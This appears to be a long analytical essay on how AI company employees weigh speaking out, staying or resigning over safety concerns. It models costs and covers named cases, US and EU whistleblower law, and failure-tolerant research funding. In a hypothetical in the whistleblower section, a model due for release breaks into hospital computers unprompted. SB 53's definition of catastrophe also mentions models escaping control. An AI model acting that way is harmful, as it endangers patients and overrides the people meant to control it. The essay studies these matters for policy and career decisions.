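Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger publicly expressed similar fears in September 2026, but Coxon gave up his job and Hubinger kept his. Someone in their position has to compare what she might change by speaking now with what she might change later if she keeps quiet.

Suppose a researcher at an AI company thinks a planned launch is a mistake. Objecting would raise the chance of a better decision by *g*, and a better decision is worth *V*. It would also add *d* to her risk of losing her position. If she kept the position, she would have a chance *f* of improving a comparable decision later. Her expected private losses, such as pay, are worth *L* to her. She should object if

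*gV* > *dfV* + *L*.

Suppose she has a 1% chance each year, for five years, of improving a decision that matters as much as this one. Her chance of improving at least one is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 4.9%. If objecting carries a 50% risk of dismissal, it reduces that chance by half, or about 2.5 percentage points. Leaving aside her private losses, she breaks even if objecting raises the chance of a better decision now by the same amount, which means about one in forty objections like hers would have to succeed.

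That is a low bar, because the influence she would protect by staying quiet is also small. People who stay quiet to save their influence for a more important moment seldom estimate how much influence they have.

### Changing the numbers

All these inputs are guesses. The 50% is too, since the retaliation rates reported earlier ranged from 21% to 82% and included milder punishments than dismissal. It is therefore worth checking which guesses matter most:

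| Change to the example | Break-even rise in the chance of a better decision now |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2.5 points |
| The risk of dismissal is 10% | 0.5 points |
| She will leave in a year anyway | 0.5 points |
| Her chance of improving a later decision is 5% a year | 11.3 points |
| This decision matters four times as much as later ones | 0.6 points |
| After dismissal, she has a 0.5% chance each year of improving such a decision from outside | 1.2 points |
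| After dismissal, that chance is 1.5% a year | Below zero |

A senior person with a 5% chance each year has much more to lose, but her objections are also more likely to succeed. The researcher in the last row would have more influence outside the organisation than inside it, so her only losses from dismissal would be private.

The example assumes that she keeps all her influence if she keeps her job. If her managers keep her on but stop inviting her to meetings, and her yearly chance falls to 0.5%, the break-even point rises to 3.7 points.

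Private losses are harder to include because they are in dollars. She could convert them by asking how much she would pay to raise the chance of a better decision by one percentage point. If she would pay $100,000, and dismissal would cost her $300,000, her expected loss of $150,000 is equivalent to 1.5 points, and dissenting would have to raise that chance by about 4 points in all to be worthwhile. Two people with the same evidence can therefore reasonably choose differently if one is poorer.

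She also has to allow for being wrong. Suppose her objection has a 5% chance of changing the decision and she is right about the launch 70% of the time. If a mistaken change does as much harm as a correct one does good, the net gain is 5% × (70% − 30%), or 2 percentage points, which is too small to justify speaking. If another week of testing makes her right 80% of the time, the gain rises to 3 points and she should speak.

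### When any one of many people could act

Being wrong is more dangerous when any one of many people could take the same step alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) called this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

Suppose 20 people at a company know a way to make an AI model help design a weapon, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each wrongly favours publishing with an independent probability of 5%. If *N* people each make the mistake with probability *p*, the chance that someone publishes is

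1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*,

which is 64% here. Nobody in the example is selfish or unusually careless. The outcome simply depends on whoever has the highest opinion of publishing. If the 20 held a majority vote and accepted the result, the chance of publication would be less than one in a billion. A vote would help much less if they had all read the same misleading report, because their mistakes would no longer be independent.

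Auctions have a similar problem. The winner may have paid too much, since all the other bidders thought the item was worth less (Armstrong, 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*).

Bostrom and colleagues give the historical example of Thomas Austin, who had a dozen or two rabbits brought to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so but had not, and the rabbits became a national pest. Another example is *The Progressive*, a magazine whose staff worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in the 1970s and published it. Only four governments are thought to have known the mechanism, and each had kept it secret. Bostrom and colleagues were less sure that publishing was a mistake in this case.

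"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" suggests three remedies. First, people can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. Second, if that is impossible, each can become more cautious as the number of people who could act grows. In one of the paper's models, a person acting alone should go ahead if her estimate of the benefit is above zero, but with four people each should wait until it is one standard deviation above zero. Her decision matters only if the other three have decided against acting, so she should ask whether she would still favour acting if she knew that. Third, people can "comply in action, defy in thought" by leaving the decision to the group, or to an institution with authority over it, while continuing to disagree.

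### When other people's silence is evidence

The second remedy depends on why the others have done nothing. Suppose disclosing a document is as likely to help as to harm. A colleague with nothing to fear would have a 20% chance of disclosing it if disclosure would help, and a 5% chance if disclosure would harm. If 19 such colleagues have the document and none has disclosed it, the chance that disclosure would help falls from 50% to 4%. If fear for their careers makes them a tenth as likely to disclose in either case, the chance falls only to 43%. A researcher should therefore find out, if she can, whether her colleagues have kept quiet because they think disclosure would do harm or because they fear for their careers.

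Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to them presumably opposed a leak, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had followed an imagined vote among those people. A vote that included the public might have gone the other way. Bostrom and colleagues concede that many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries, though people may remember the successes better than the failures.

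*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that conformity, loyalty and the punishment of dissenters already hold people back, so another general reason to defer would do more harm than good. Bostrom and colleagues accept that such pressures could make the curse beneficial overall, but suspect that the pressures have weakened in science, which now rewards originality. A reader also objected that the model assumes everyone acts for the common good. Many of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed.

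The case for restraint is strongest when an action is irreversible, one person can take it alone, and well-informed colleagues with nothing to fear have decided against it. Publishing model weights, or instructions for an attack, could meet all three conditions. Criticising an employer's safety record usually doesn't, because it gives nobody a dangerous capability and the company can respond.

The curse matters even less for a proposal inside a company. If 20 people each have a 5% chance of proposing the same bad project, there is a 64% chance that a panel will hear about it. But if the panel rejects nine out of ten bad projects, the chance that this one goes ahead is about 6%, so the company mostly risks an hour of the panel's time.

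The curse can also work in reverse, when any one person can block an action. Suppose an unusual project needs approval from five managers, each of whom wrongly rejects good projects 20% of the time. At least one of them will reject a good project 67% of the time. A manager who alone opposes a project has the same reason to doubt her judgment as an employee who alone favours a leak.

### The case for staying

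Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits and wrote that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He did not think Anthropic or anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence.

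He joined anyway because he thinks AI companies can do useful things that outsiders can't do as well, such as safety research on the newest models or showing governments credible evidence of danger. He believes Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. His decision depends on whether his own work there would help, and he thinks it can help even at a harmful company.

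One reader, Greg Colbourn, replied that the essay "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic". He and Carlsmith disagree less about the danger than about what one person would achieve by staying away. Carlsmith expects others to build superintelligence if Anthropic stops, so he does not think it should shut down on its own today. But every worried researcher could make the same argument, and if they all accept it, the companies get the staff they need. Carlsmith acknowledges that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent, and says he is mostly accepting that he will add to the problem.

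In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, an online discussion from 2025, Neel Nanda, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, made a narrower case for staying. He thought a ban on superintelligence was politically unrealistic. He expected that if he called for one, either nobody would notice or his colleagues would, and some would resent the trouble it caused the company. He was more hopeful about internal memos and sharing alarming examples of AI behaviour on popular company channels. He also asked critics to remember that "disagreement is also a plausible hypothesis" when a researcher declines to protest.

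In terms of the rule, Nanda expects a small gain from speaking publicly and a large loss of later influence. A researcher who believes she has that kind of influence can check that belief against her record. If she had a 30% chance each year of improving an important decision, she would have only a 17% chance of going five years without doing so. This check is useless for someone who claims a 1% chance, because she should expect to go five years without success.

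### The case for speaking while employed

Nate Soares, who had urged people to state their fears plainly, answered Nanda in the same discussion. He thought policymakers were confused partly because people at AI companies never said that the world would be better off without the race. Company leaders talk about risk, but he saw a "huge difference" between that and asking governments to stop everyone, including the leaders' own companies. He guessed that even 12 respected people at one company could make the subject easier to discuss there by speaking up. Nanda doubted the message would spread far, and would have been surprised if more than 50 employees across the industry said it.

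An Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable called the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless" and thought a moratorium of a few decades would be a substantial improvement. They often said such things inside Anthropic without much social penalty, but did not expect the same to be true at other companies. An OpenAI employee who opposed any pause still supported a colleague who had spoken his mind on the subject.

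In September 2026 Hubinger and Samuel Marks went further by publicly supporting a colleague who had just resigned. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes Marks, who was speaking only for himself, as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Soares had expected that Anthropic's staff could go this far, because Hubinger was already speaking openly there in 2025, and their posts suggest he was right. The posts are weak evidence about companies whose leaders are less willing to discuss extinction.

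Nanda and Soares also disagreed about what a researcher should do if her company objects. Nanda expected that someone who criticised the AI race in an interview would probably lose permission to give more. He thought she might be dismissed only if she repeatedly ignored instructions, and he considered that normal for a large company. Soares thought a researcher who had to hide such a belief to keep talking about her work would mislead the public by making the situation look under control. He advised her to challenge the first warning, because the company might change its policy. If it didn't, he thought she should consider leaving and giving that as the reason.

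People can also overestimate the risk. A former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher remembered a vague fear of speaking publicly, even when he hardly cared whether he stayed at OpenAI. He suggested looking for statements so reasonable that the company would clearly be in the wrong if it fired someone for making them. Being fired for such a statement does less damage to a person's reputation and cause, though they would still lose their salary.

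### The case for leaving

Someone who resigns is certain to lose her position. With the earlier numbers, resigning is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a better decision by at least 4.9 percentage points, instead of 2.5. Any influence she gains outside lowers that threshold.

Coxon had less to lose than many of his colleagues. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and Mills reported that his equity would have vested two months later. He still had equity in OpenAI. He told Mills that he no longer gained from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which made it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he resigned because he expected the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners.

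He also wanted to influence the people he left behind. He called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Nolan reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes".

Few people who resign can expect an audience as large as Coxon's. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, wrote in *Why I Left Anthropic* that he had only wanted to say goodbye honestly before a period of quiet, and that he was surprised to be invited onto podcasts and news programmes.

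Suppose one resignation in 20 attracts wide attention and has a 20% chance of improving an important decision, while the other 19 each have a 0.5% chance. The average chance is about 1.5%. A researcher with a 4.9% chance of improving such a decision by staying would lose influence by resigning, unless she had useful work to go to.

If she leaves, she also loses access to information. Buck Shlegeris, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, guessed that working inside a frontier company would be as informative for him as seeing 2.5 months into the future. He runs an outside research group, so someone with fewer contacts might lose more. His estimate covers only information, not her chance to object before a decision becomes final.

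Some people would leave if enough others did. The Anthropic employee who supported a moratorium would probably have quit if large numbers of people at rival companies had agreed and been willing to act. Without that, they thought Anthropic would only lose ground to competitors. A private survey across companies could help test whether enough people would act, with less harm to careers than a series of individual resignations.

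### Replaceability, money and secrets

The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours concludes in *Should you work at a frontier AI company* that "it's complicated" and that the answer depends on the role, the company and the person. The organisation updated the article in May 2024 after events of the previous year had made it more concerned about such jobs.

The loss from dismissal depends partly on who would replace the researcher. If her replacement would have a 0.6% chance each year of improving a decision, the world loses only about 1.9 points of influence when she goes, instead of 4.9. At a 50% risk of dismissal, her dissent then needs to raise the chance of a better decision now by only about 1 point to be worth the risk. But a company that has just dismissed a critic may choose someone less likely to object, who would make up for little of the loss.

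An employee's savings determine how long she can look for another job. If her household spends $8,000 a month and has $60,000 in accessible savings, the money would last seven and a half months without income. Unvested equity doesn't help because she may lose it, and she may not be able to sell vested shares in a private company quickly. That time could double if her partner has a salary, or halve if a child has medical costs.

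Someone on a work visa who loses her job may have 60 days to find a new sponsor, and that deadline can matter more than her savings. If her partner and children depend on her visa, they face the same deadline. Before she speaks out, she can ask an immigration lawyer about other visas and look for employers willing to sponsor her. A colleague with citizenship doesn't face this deadline, so his assessment of the risk may not apply to her.

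Carlsmith plans to keep his living costs and financial commitments low enough that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why he would take equity at all, since a finding that further training was unsafe could cost him a great deal of money. Carlsmith acknowledges some remaining risk that the money will affect his judgement. Refusing equity removes part of that risk but leaves a person with less to live on after a dispute.

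A researcher who breaks a promise of confidentiality gives her employer a reason to dismiss her and may face a lawsuit. The company may also share less with the safety staff who remain, which reduces their influence as well as hers. She can often avoid this by giving her opinion without the evidence behind it. Saying "I think this company is moving too fast" reveals much less than an internal test result. If the evidence itself has to be disclosed, she should speak to a lawyer before copying or sending anything, because an improper copy can become the main issue in a dispute about safety.

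### Making dissent cheaper and better founded

Some protections are easiest to get before the job starts, while the company still wants to hire the person. Carlsmith agreed with Anthropic that he would need approval only for writing about his work there. He could write freely on other subjects, including AI, if he made clear that he was speaking for himself. He acknowledged that informal pressure could still restrain him, and said he would see being unable to write as he wanted as a strong reason to leave.

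Someone already employed can begin with a low-risk step, such as a private memo. If the memo carries a 5% risk of dismissal, it has to raise the chance of a better decision by only a quarter of a percentage point to be worth sending. She may also learn from the reply that she has misunderstood the plan, or that her manager agrees but needs support. Before going further, she can ask the person most committed to the launch for the best argument against her view, and write down what result would change her mind. Two colleagues who check the evidence separately are more useful than ten who have only heard her account of it. She should also keep a dated record of what she raised and with whom, without taking confidential material home.

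These steps take time, so they are better suited to a plan that is months away than to a launch tomorrow. If the decision will be irreversible in a week, raising a rough objection now may be more useful than taking the time to prepare a careful one.

People can also decide in advance what would make them leave, before a higher salary or loyalty to colleagues affects the answer. One Anthropic employee published some of the conditions they had written down, including a serious or wilful breach of the company's safety policy and a loss of trust in the integrity of its leaders. A critic later asked what could count as a breach if the company was free to rewrite the policy first. A condition is harder to explain away if it names an event that the employee could recognise whatever the policy says, such as the release of a model that had failed a particular safety test.

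## Laws, contracts and funding rules that lower the cost

Joe Carlsmith could negotiate his freedom to write because Anthropic wanted to hire him. Laws and published policies can protect people with less bargaining power, but mostly when those people report a danger or illegal conduct. Someone who wants money for an unusual project instead needs a funder willing to wait for results.

### What the laws cover

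Sayidali and colleagues point out that the United States has no single whistleblower law. Most laws for private-sector workers protect only reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, so the "Right to Warn" signatories found them of little help.

California partly filled this gap with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, describes two levels of protection. Any employee of a frontier developer may tell the authorities about a breach of the law, including SB 53's rule that large developers follow their published safety plans. Employees who work on the risk of serious safety incidents may also report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law.

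A single incident counts as catastrophic only if it threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause over $1 billion of damage. The AI model must also give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. If a criminal directs a model to attack a power grid, the danger doesn't count as catastrophic, even if it could kill more than 50 people. New York, by contrast, protects employees who report a significant danger to even one person.

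California's legislators removed contractors from the bill's protections before passing it, according to a State Assembly analysis. LawAI considers this a serious gap because AI companies often hire contractors to test their models.

Senator Chuck Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill in the US Congress, would protect current and former employees and contractors. They could report a breach of federal law, security weak enough to let someone steal an advanced AI system, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger, even if the danger is not catastrophic.

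In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated bill, which was not yet law, on 8 December. Negotiators had worked from the House's version and the committee's own, rather than one that the full Senate had amended, so the whistleblower text was not automatically included.

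The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, offered similar remedies, but only to people who report a breach of federal AI law, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. On 23 July, Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, without the whistleblower section. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post from the Canary Institute, notes that an employee could still report an incident through the bill's confidential channel, but her employer could then fire her.

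The FRONTIER Act would also override state rules on safety transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and a summary by Trahan's office (2026) lists SB 53 among the laws it targets. SB 53's ban on retaliation might survive, but employees could not report breaches of transparency rules that no longer applied. The bill was still in a House committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

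The AI Act extends the European Union's general whistleblower directive, which dates from 2019, to breaches of the Act from 2 August 2026. The directive covers employees, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and people who help a whistleblower. They can report to their company or a regulator, and can go public if nobody acts within about three months or if they reasonably believe the danger is imminent. The EU's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, has run an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025.

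| | California's SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act and the defence-bill amendment | EU directive and AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | Employees, with extra rights for those who work on safety risks | Current and former employees and contractors | Anyone with a work-related connection, and their helpers |
| What they may report | Breaches of the law, and catastrophic dangers | Breaches of federal law, weak security, and a failure to deal with a substantial danger | Breaches of the AI Act |
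| Whom they may tell | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | The company, regulators and, in some cases, the public |
| Remedies | Damages, court orders and legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal costs | Set by each country, with the burden of proof on the employer |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Not law | In force |

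### One disclosure under each law

Suppose a safety tester in San Francisco finds that a model due for release next week sometimes breaks into hospital computers without anyone telling it to. She thinks an attack might kill 20 people. Her managers add a filter she considers inadequate and keep the release date, so she writes to the US Justice Department.

SB 53 wouldn't protect her for this report, because 20 deaths are too few to meet its threshold. It would protect her if she reasonably believed that another 31 people could be seriously injured, or that the release broke the company's published safety plan, so she should read the plan before she writes.

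Grassley's bill would probably protect her, but the company could argue that the filter was an appropriate response. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that she would have to establish both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and they want Congress to delete the second requirement. The bill requires slightly less than that, because she would need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. But it doesn't define "appropriately". Read literally, it might also leave her first warning to her manager unprotected, since the company would not yet have had a chance to respond.

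A colleague in Paris with the same evidence could report a breach of the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. The tester in San Francisco could also use the AI Office's anonymous reporting tool, but European law would do little to stop a US company from firing her.

| Person | SB 53 | Grassley's bill | Great American AI Act draft | EU rules, if she works there |
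| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company's own tester | No, the danger is too small | Probably | Only if the company broke federal AI law | Probably |
| A contractor doing the same tests | No | Probably | Only if the company broke federal AI law | Probably |
| An evaluator employed by METR | No | Not against the AI company | Probably not | Perhaps |
| An engineer proposing an unusual project | No | No | No | No |

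Grassley's bill defines an employer as someone who pays the whistleblower for work. The bill would therefore stop METR from punishing its evaluator for reporting a danger, but it wouldn't stop the AI company from ending METR's access. Gitau and colleagues propose forbidding developers to retaliate against anyone who has a written agreement giving them access to an unreleased AI system.

None of the laws would help the engineer who proposed a $200,000 trial and missed a promotion when it failed. A court is much better able to decide whether a company punished someone for reporting a danger than whether the engineer's idea was worth funding.

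### Proof, delay and lost shares

Both SB 53 and Grassley's bill make retaliation easier to prove. An employee has to show that her report contributed to her dismissal, and the company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. In the earlier example, a company dismissed half of the critics who broke an information rule but only 5% of the others who broke it. A critic who had made a protected report could use those figures against the company, and her lawyers could demand the records in a lawsuit.

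Under Grassley's bill, a worker who alleges retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department and could go to court only if it had not decided within 180 days. By then, a household that started with $60,000 in savings and spent $8,000 a month would have about six weeks of money left. A worker who had 60 days to find a new visa sponsor might have left the country four months earlier. Gitau and colleagues recommend explicitly protecting immigration status and letting workers get a court order once there is reasonable cause to believe the employer retaliated.

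Double back pay may not make up for lost unvested shares, which for many AI researchers are a larger loss than salary. Courts have not settled how to treat such shares. Someone who lost 18 months of a $300,000 salary would get $900,000 plus interest, but if she also lost $3 million in unvested shares, she might not get them back.

SB 53 left California's existing maximum fine for retaliation at $10,000, which is negligible for a company with over $500 million in revenue. Gitau and colleagues suggest fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $50 million.

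Unlike these laws, the False Claims Act pays whistleblowers for useful reports by giving them a share of what the government recovers, usually 15% to 30%. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* credits whistleblowers with about 70% of the government's civil fraud recoveries between 1987 and 2023. Paying for AI warnings in the same way would be hard, because a prevented accident leaves no money to recover.

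### The case against broad protection

To report a dangerous model, an employee may have to explain how it works or how to attack it. Grassley's bill would let her tell any of the 535 members of Congress, and a company could reasonably doubt that all of their offices can keep those details secret. US law already lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer when they suspect a breach of the law, but this eases the concern about commercial secrets more than the concern about security. Congress could reduce the security risk by naming one agency with secure facilities to receive technical details.

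Gitau and colleagues also want to protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when a serious danger is imminent. This would help if regulators ignored a warning, as they did with Bernie Madoff's fraud. But an employee might publish an attack method because she wrongly thinks a danger is imminent, and she couldn't take it back. A law could protect her for publishing a warning but not the method.

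Protection may also encourage weaker warnings. When the tester in the earlier example faced no penalty for warning, she also gave warnings whenever a delay suited her. The laws require employees to reasonably believe what they report, which is meant to prevent this. Speaking up also remains somewhat difficult under these laws, since lawsuits are slow and few people want to sue their employer.

Bad-faith claims are a bigger problem for one proposed improvement. Gitau and colleagues want courts to presume retaliation when a company punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the company shows otherwise. A poor performer who expected to lose her job could then file a report every three months. She would need a reasonable basis for each report, and the company could still prove that it dismissed her for poor work. But the presumption would always cover a safety officer who reports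 problems every month. Courts might do better to treat the timing as evidence of retaliation than to presume it.

Some organisations warn that too many transparency requirements could put AI companies at a competitive disadvantage, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. This argument is more persuasive against compulsory reports than against a ban on punishing employees. LawAI points out in a post on Grassley's bill that even commentators who usually put innovation first, such as Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, have welcomed AI whistleblower protections.

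### What companies can promise

A company can protect more kinds of dissent than the law does. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, published in 2024, bans retaliation, describes an anonymous hotline and confirms that staff may speak to government agencies. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* found that OpenAI was the only one of seven leading companies to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Publishing a policy lets outsiders compare what a company promised with what it later does, but neither a policy nor a hotline settled the dispute over Korbak, Wang and Balesni.

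After the dispute over Kokotajlo's contract, Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms. It said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. That October it promised not to use such terms to discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

SB 53 forbids contracts that stop protected employees from making protected reports, so a company can't get around the law with a broad non-disclosure or non-disparagement agreement (OnLabor, *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*). The law doesn't give former employees a general right to criticise the company in a newspaper. Grassley's bill would stop anyone from signing away its protections, but Gitau and colleagues want it to also ban companies from discouraging protected reports. An unenforceable clause can still silence someone who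 doesn't know it is unenforceable or can't afford a lawyer to find out.

SB 53 also requires large developers to give safety staff an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and brief directors every quarter. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) adds that staff must receive written notice of their rights each year. But anonymity is weak in a small team, because if only four people saw a test result, the company can narrow the source of a report to those four. LawAI also found that anyone can use the channel in good faith, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. Someone with an honest hunch may therefore use the channel and still have no claim if the company identifies and punishes her.

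There is little public evidence about how often people use these channels or what happens afterwards. From 2027, California's attorney general must report annually on the disclosures the office receives from protected employees. A low number will be hard to interpret because it could mean that employees had few concerns or that they didn't report them, as with the low error counts in the hospital units Amy Edmondson studied. Companies could make the number easier to interpret by also publishing how many internal reports led to a change, and by asking staff in an anonymous survey whether they had kept a safety concern to themselves.

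Rules for working with outside evaluators would help people who don't see themselves as whistleblowers. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for such rules after their dismissal. Suppose a researcher sends 200 messages to METR during an investigation, and each has a 1% chance of containing something a manager later judges too sensitive. The chance that at least one message gives the company grounds to dismiss her is then 87%. A usable policy would list what she may share without asking, and name someone who must answer her other requests within a day or two. If she kept that person's written replies, she and the company would have much less to argue about later.

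### Paying for early failure

Companies and funders need different rules for people whose ideas are merely unusual. *Motivating Innovation* (2011), by the economist Gustavo Manso, examines how to pay such people. In his model, a worker can use an established method, try a new one or do very little. The new method will probably fail, but trying it shows whether it is worth using again.

Suppose a researcher has five years and can use an established method or a new one. The established method succeeds in half of all years. The new method has a 25% chance of being sound. If it is sound, it succeeds every year, and if not, it never succeeds. She tries the new method first and returns to the established one if it fails in the first year.

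| Expected successes over five years | Established method | Try the new method first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The funder pays for all five years | 2.5 | 2.75 |
| The funder stops if the first year fails | 1.5 | 1.25 |

The new method is the better choice for a researcher only if she can survive a bad first year. If her funder reviews her after a year, she will therefore choose the established method, even if the funder wants something new.

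Manso found that the best contract tolerates early failure, and sometimes rewards it, while paying well for later success. In the example, the new method fails in 75% of first years and the established one in 50%, so an early failure is mild evidence that she tried the new method. She might also have done nothing, so most of the reward has to depend on later results.

In a laboratory experiment that Florian Ederer and Manso published in 2013, people managed a simulated lemonade stand. Those paid only for results in the second half explored more and were more likely to find the best strategy than those paid a fixed wage or paid for results throughout. The threat of early dismissal reduced exploration.

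### The Howard Hughes comparison

In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Manso looked for the same effect among working scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private US funder, supports biomedical researchers for five years at a time, lets them change direction and is lenient at the first review. If it ends its support, it phases the money out over about two years. A standard NIH grant usually lasts three to five years and pays for a defined project.

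The study compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 similar scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards and mostly relied on NIH grants. After adjusting for differences in their earlier careers, it estimated that HHMI's support had these effects:

| Outcome | Difference for HHMI scientists |
| --- | --- |
| All papers | 39% more |
| Papers among the most cited 1% | 96% more |
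| Papers cited less than the scientist's own least-cited earlier work | 35% more |

The last row makes the result more convincing. Manso's theory predicts that people who take more risks will have more hits and more flops, as happened here, whereas simply picking better scientists should have given HHMI more hits and fewer flops. Publishing more could also partly explain the increase in both.

HHMI did not choose its scientists at random, however. It also gave them more money as well as more time, so the study can't separate the effect of tolerance from that of a bigger budget. A funder that copied the five-year terms without the extra money might get a smaller benefit. Prestige could also have attracted citations, but Azoulay, Toby Stuart and Yanbo Wang found in 2014 that an HHMI appointment gave a scientist's existing papers only a small, short-lived boost.

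Tolerating failure also has a cost that the comparison leaves out, because a five-year grant to someone whose idea failed in the first year uses money that could have paid for another person's attempt. HHMI chose people with outstanding records, so its results are weak evidence for giving every newcomer five years of funding.

### Lotteries and single champions

Longer grants help only the people who win them. Some funders have also changed their selection process to give a better chance to unusual proposals, which reviewers tend to mark down.

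New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional health research. Reviewers check that each proposal is sound and potentially transformative, and the council then draws the winners at random from those that pass. The British Academy began a similar trial for small grants in 2022. If a funder judges 40 proposals good enough and can pay for 10, the proposal ranked 15th has a 25% chance in a lottery but would get nothing if funding followed rank. The proposal ranked fifth falls from certain funding to the same 25%, so a lottery does little harm only if reviewers can't reliably judge which of the two is better.

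In a survey of applicants to the New Zealand council, 63% accepted a lottery for Explorer Grants, but only 40% did for other grants. The survey didn't measure whether the winners did better science. A lottery makes that easier to study, because a funder can follow winners and losers for ten years knowing that only chance separated them. A lottery can't help a proposal that reviewers reject as unsound because it is unfamiliar.

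Other funders let one person override the reviewers' combined scores. Denmark's Villum Foundation lets each reviewer in its Villum Experiment programme pick one proposal regardless of the other reviewers' scores. At ARPA-E, the US Energy Department's agency for speculative research, programme directors can depart from reviewers' rankings. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney found that these directors preferred proposals on which reviewers disagreed, especially if at least one reviewer rated them highly, and that the agency funded more creative ideas as a result.

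If each of six reviewers has an independent 10% chance of loving an unusual proposal, there is a 47% chance that at least one will, but only about a 0.1% chance that four will. Funding any proposal that one reviewer loves also lets through bad projects, but the loss is usually limited to the grant money, unlike the harm from irreversible actions in the unilateralist's curse.

AI safety funders have more often backed projects with a single champion than chosen projects by lottery. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, designed its process to favour projects that at least one adviser is excited about over projects that everyone mildly likes. It also gives selected people their own budgets for fast grants. Manifund, a non-profit funding platform, has given individuals similar budgets for AI safety grants since 2023. The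 FTX Future Fund did the same on a larger scale in 2022, until the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed and left some recipients without money they had been promised.

Open Philanthropy's AI Fellowship paid some doctoral students for up to five years, on terms similar to HHMI's but for people at the start of their careers. None of these funders appears to have run a lottery among AI safety applicants or published a comparison of its champions' choices with what a committee would have funded. They could start at little expense by recording every adviser's score before the champion decides, then checking some years later whether the advisers or the champion had picked better projects.
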